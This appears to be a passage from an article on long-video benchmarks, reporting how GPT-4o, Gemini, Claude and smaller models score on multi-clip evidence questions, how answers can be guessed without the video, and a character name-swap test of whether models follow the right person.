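In one format, the model has to name the two clips that contain the answers. In the other, it answers a four-option question about a visual detail of the cause, such as the colour of the creature's energy blasts.

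| | One clip, the cause | Both clips | Visual detail | Visual detail, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.8% | 1.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 11.4% | 59.2% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.6% | 9.3% | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5% | 3.9% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| People | 78.2% | 79.3% | 88.2% | n/a |

The models do far worse than people at naming both clips, and their scores fall further as the clips get farther apart. People's scores don't fall, although the sample is small.

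However, the vague word doesn't seem to make the models find both clips. With the clips in their normal order, GPT-4o named the cause correctly 39.2% of the time but named both clips correctly only 9.4% of the time. In about three quarters of the cases where it found the cause, it named the wrong clip for the effect. This is probably because the models receive the full narration as text. They can read that the memorial service was for Superman, and then have only one clip to find in the video. A strong preference for early clips also plays a part, since the cause normally comes first. With the clips reversed, GPT-4o found the effect more often than the cause.

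Nor is the haystack very large. A chance level of 9.8% means that a model chooses among about ten clips.

### Needed in principle, guessed in practice

On the visual-detail questions, GPT-4o got 47.5% right with neither the video nor the narration, so about two thirds of its margin over chance didn't depend on either. Li, Chao and Li attribute this to what the models had learned about the films. Questions that require naming a clip are much harder to answer without the video. GPT-4o named the cause only 3.8% of the time without it, because neither the narration nor general knowledge identifies the clips.

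Models can also answer some HERBench questions without seeing the video. Ben-Ami and colleagues removed about 10% of the questions because at least three of four small language models could answer them blind. In Video-Index, a 2026 model given no video scored 48.0% on HERBench, as good as the best result in the table above for a model given the right frames.

How can a question that needs three or more clips be so easy to guess? Take the question of which action did not occur in a kitchen video. To be certain, a viewer has to find the other four. But each action found removes an option, and a partial search already pays:

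| Actions found, out of four | Chance of guessing the right option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 100% |

A model that has seen no video can also guess from plausibility. If four of the actions belong to making coffee and the fifth is peeling a carrot, the fifth is probably the answer.

Software-generated wrong options can leave a different kind of clue. For HERBench's questions about the order of five actions, the software makes each wrong option by either swapping two actions in the true order or shifting the whole sequence along. The true order is then one change away from every wrong option, while the wrong options are often two changes away from each other, so a model could identify the true order from the options alone. The 13 models in the paper averaged only 25.5% on this task, so they evidently didn't do this, but a stronger model might.

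*TRACE* (2026) introduces VES-Bench, which has the strictest check so far that a question needs all its evidence. Each question comes with a list of the stretches of video it needs, 3.4 on average. A person and a vision model separately try to answer with each stretch removed in turn, and the question stays only if both find that they need every stretch to settle the answer. Language models also try each question from its wording alone, and from the wording plus a summary of the video, and any question they solve is dropped. Partial evidence can still raise a model's score, since an incomplete set of stretches can eliminate two of the four options without settling the answer.

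### Does the model know whom the question is about?

InfiniBench's questions about the order of a named character's outfits look like a good test of whether models can combine evidence from several moments. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues checked whether models that answer correctly are following that character. They changed the name in the question, for example from Sheldon to Leonard in *The Big Bang Theory*, but kept the video and answer options the same. The correct answer should usually change, because different characters wear different clothes.

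| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed | Name of same gender | Name of other gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.2% | 30.6% | 16.9% | 43.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 23.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% | 20.0% |

On two other series, the answer changed even less often, in 4% to 17% of cases. The models' answers seem to depend on whether the question is about a man or a woman, but hardly on which man. Doubling the frames from 16 to 32 raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by nine points but didn't make it more likely to change its answer when the name changed.

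The name swap is an imperfect test because the new character's outfits may not match any of the options, which leaves even a model that follows the characters with no right answer to switch to. One of the five options is "I don't know", but the models rarely choose it. A model that never chooses it would score 25% by chance, not 20%, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video does no better than that. This flaw is less likely to explain the gap between the two kinds of swap, because both have it.

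When the researchers removed the options and asked the models to describe the outfits in order, none of the 151 answers from the three small models was fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 61.2% with the options, got 14 out of 52 fully right. The researchers also count how often a model answers every question about an episode correctly. Gemini did so for one episode in 20, which is about the rate expected by chance from a model that is right 61% of the time, since each episode has six or seven questions.

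Giving Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2 the exact frames in which the outfits appear added about 20 points to their scores on *Castle*, whose episodes last about 41 minutes, but nothing on *The Big Bang Theory*, whose episodes last about 19. With 16 frames per episode, the frames from *Castle* are about two and a half minutes apart, so the models had been missing many of the outfits. On the shorter episodes, they had mostly received the frames they needed but still couldn't say who was wearing what.
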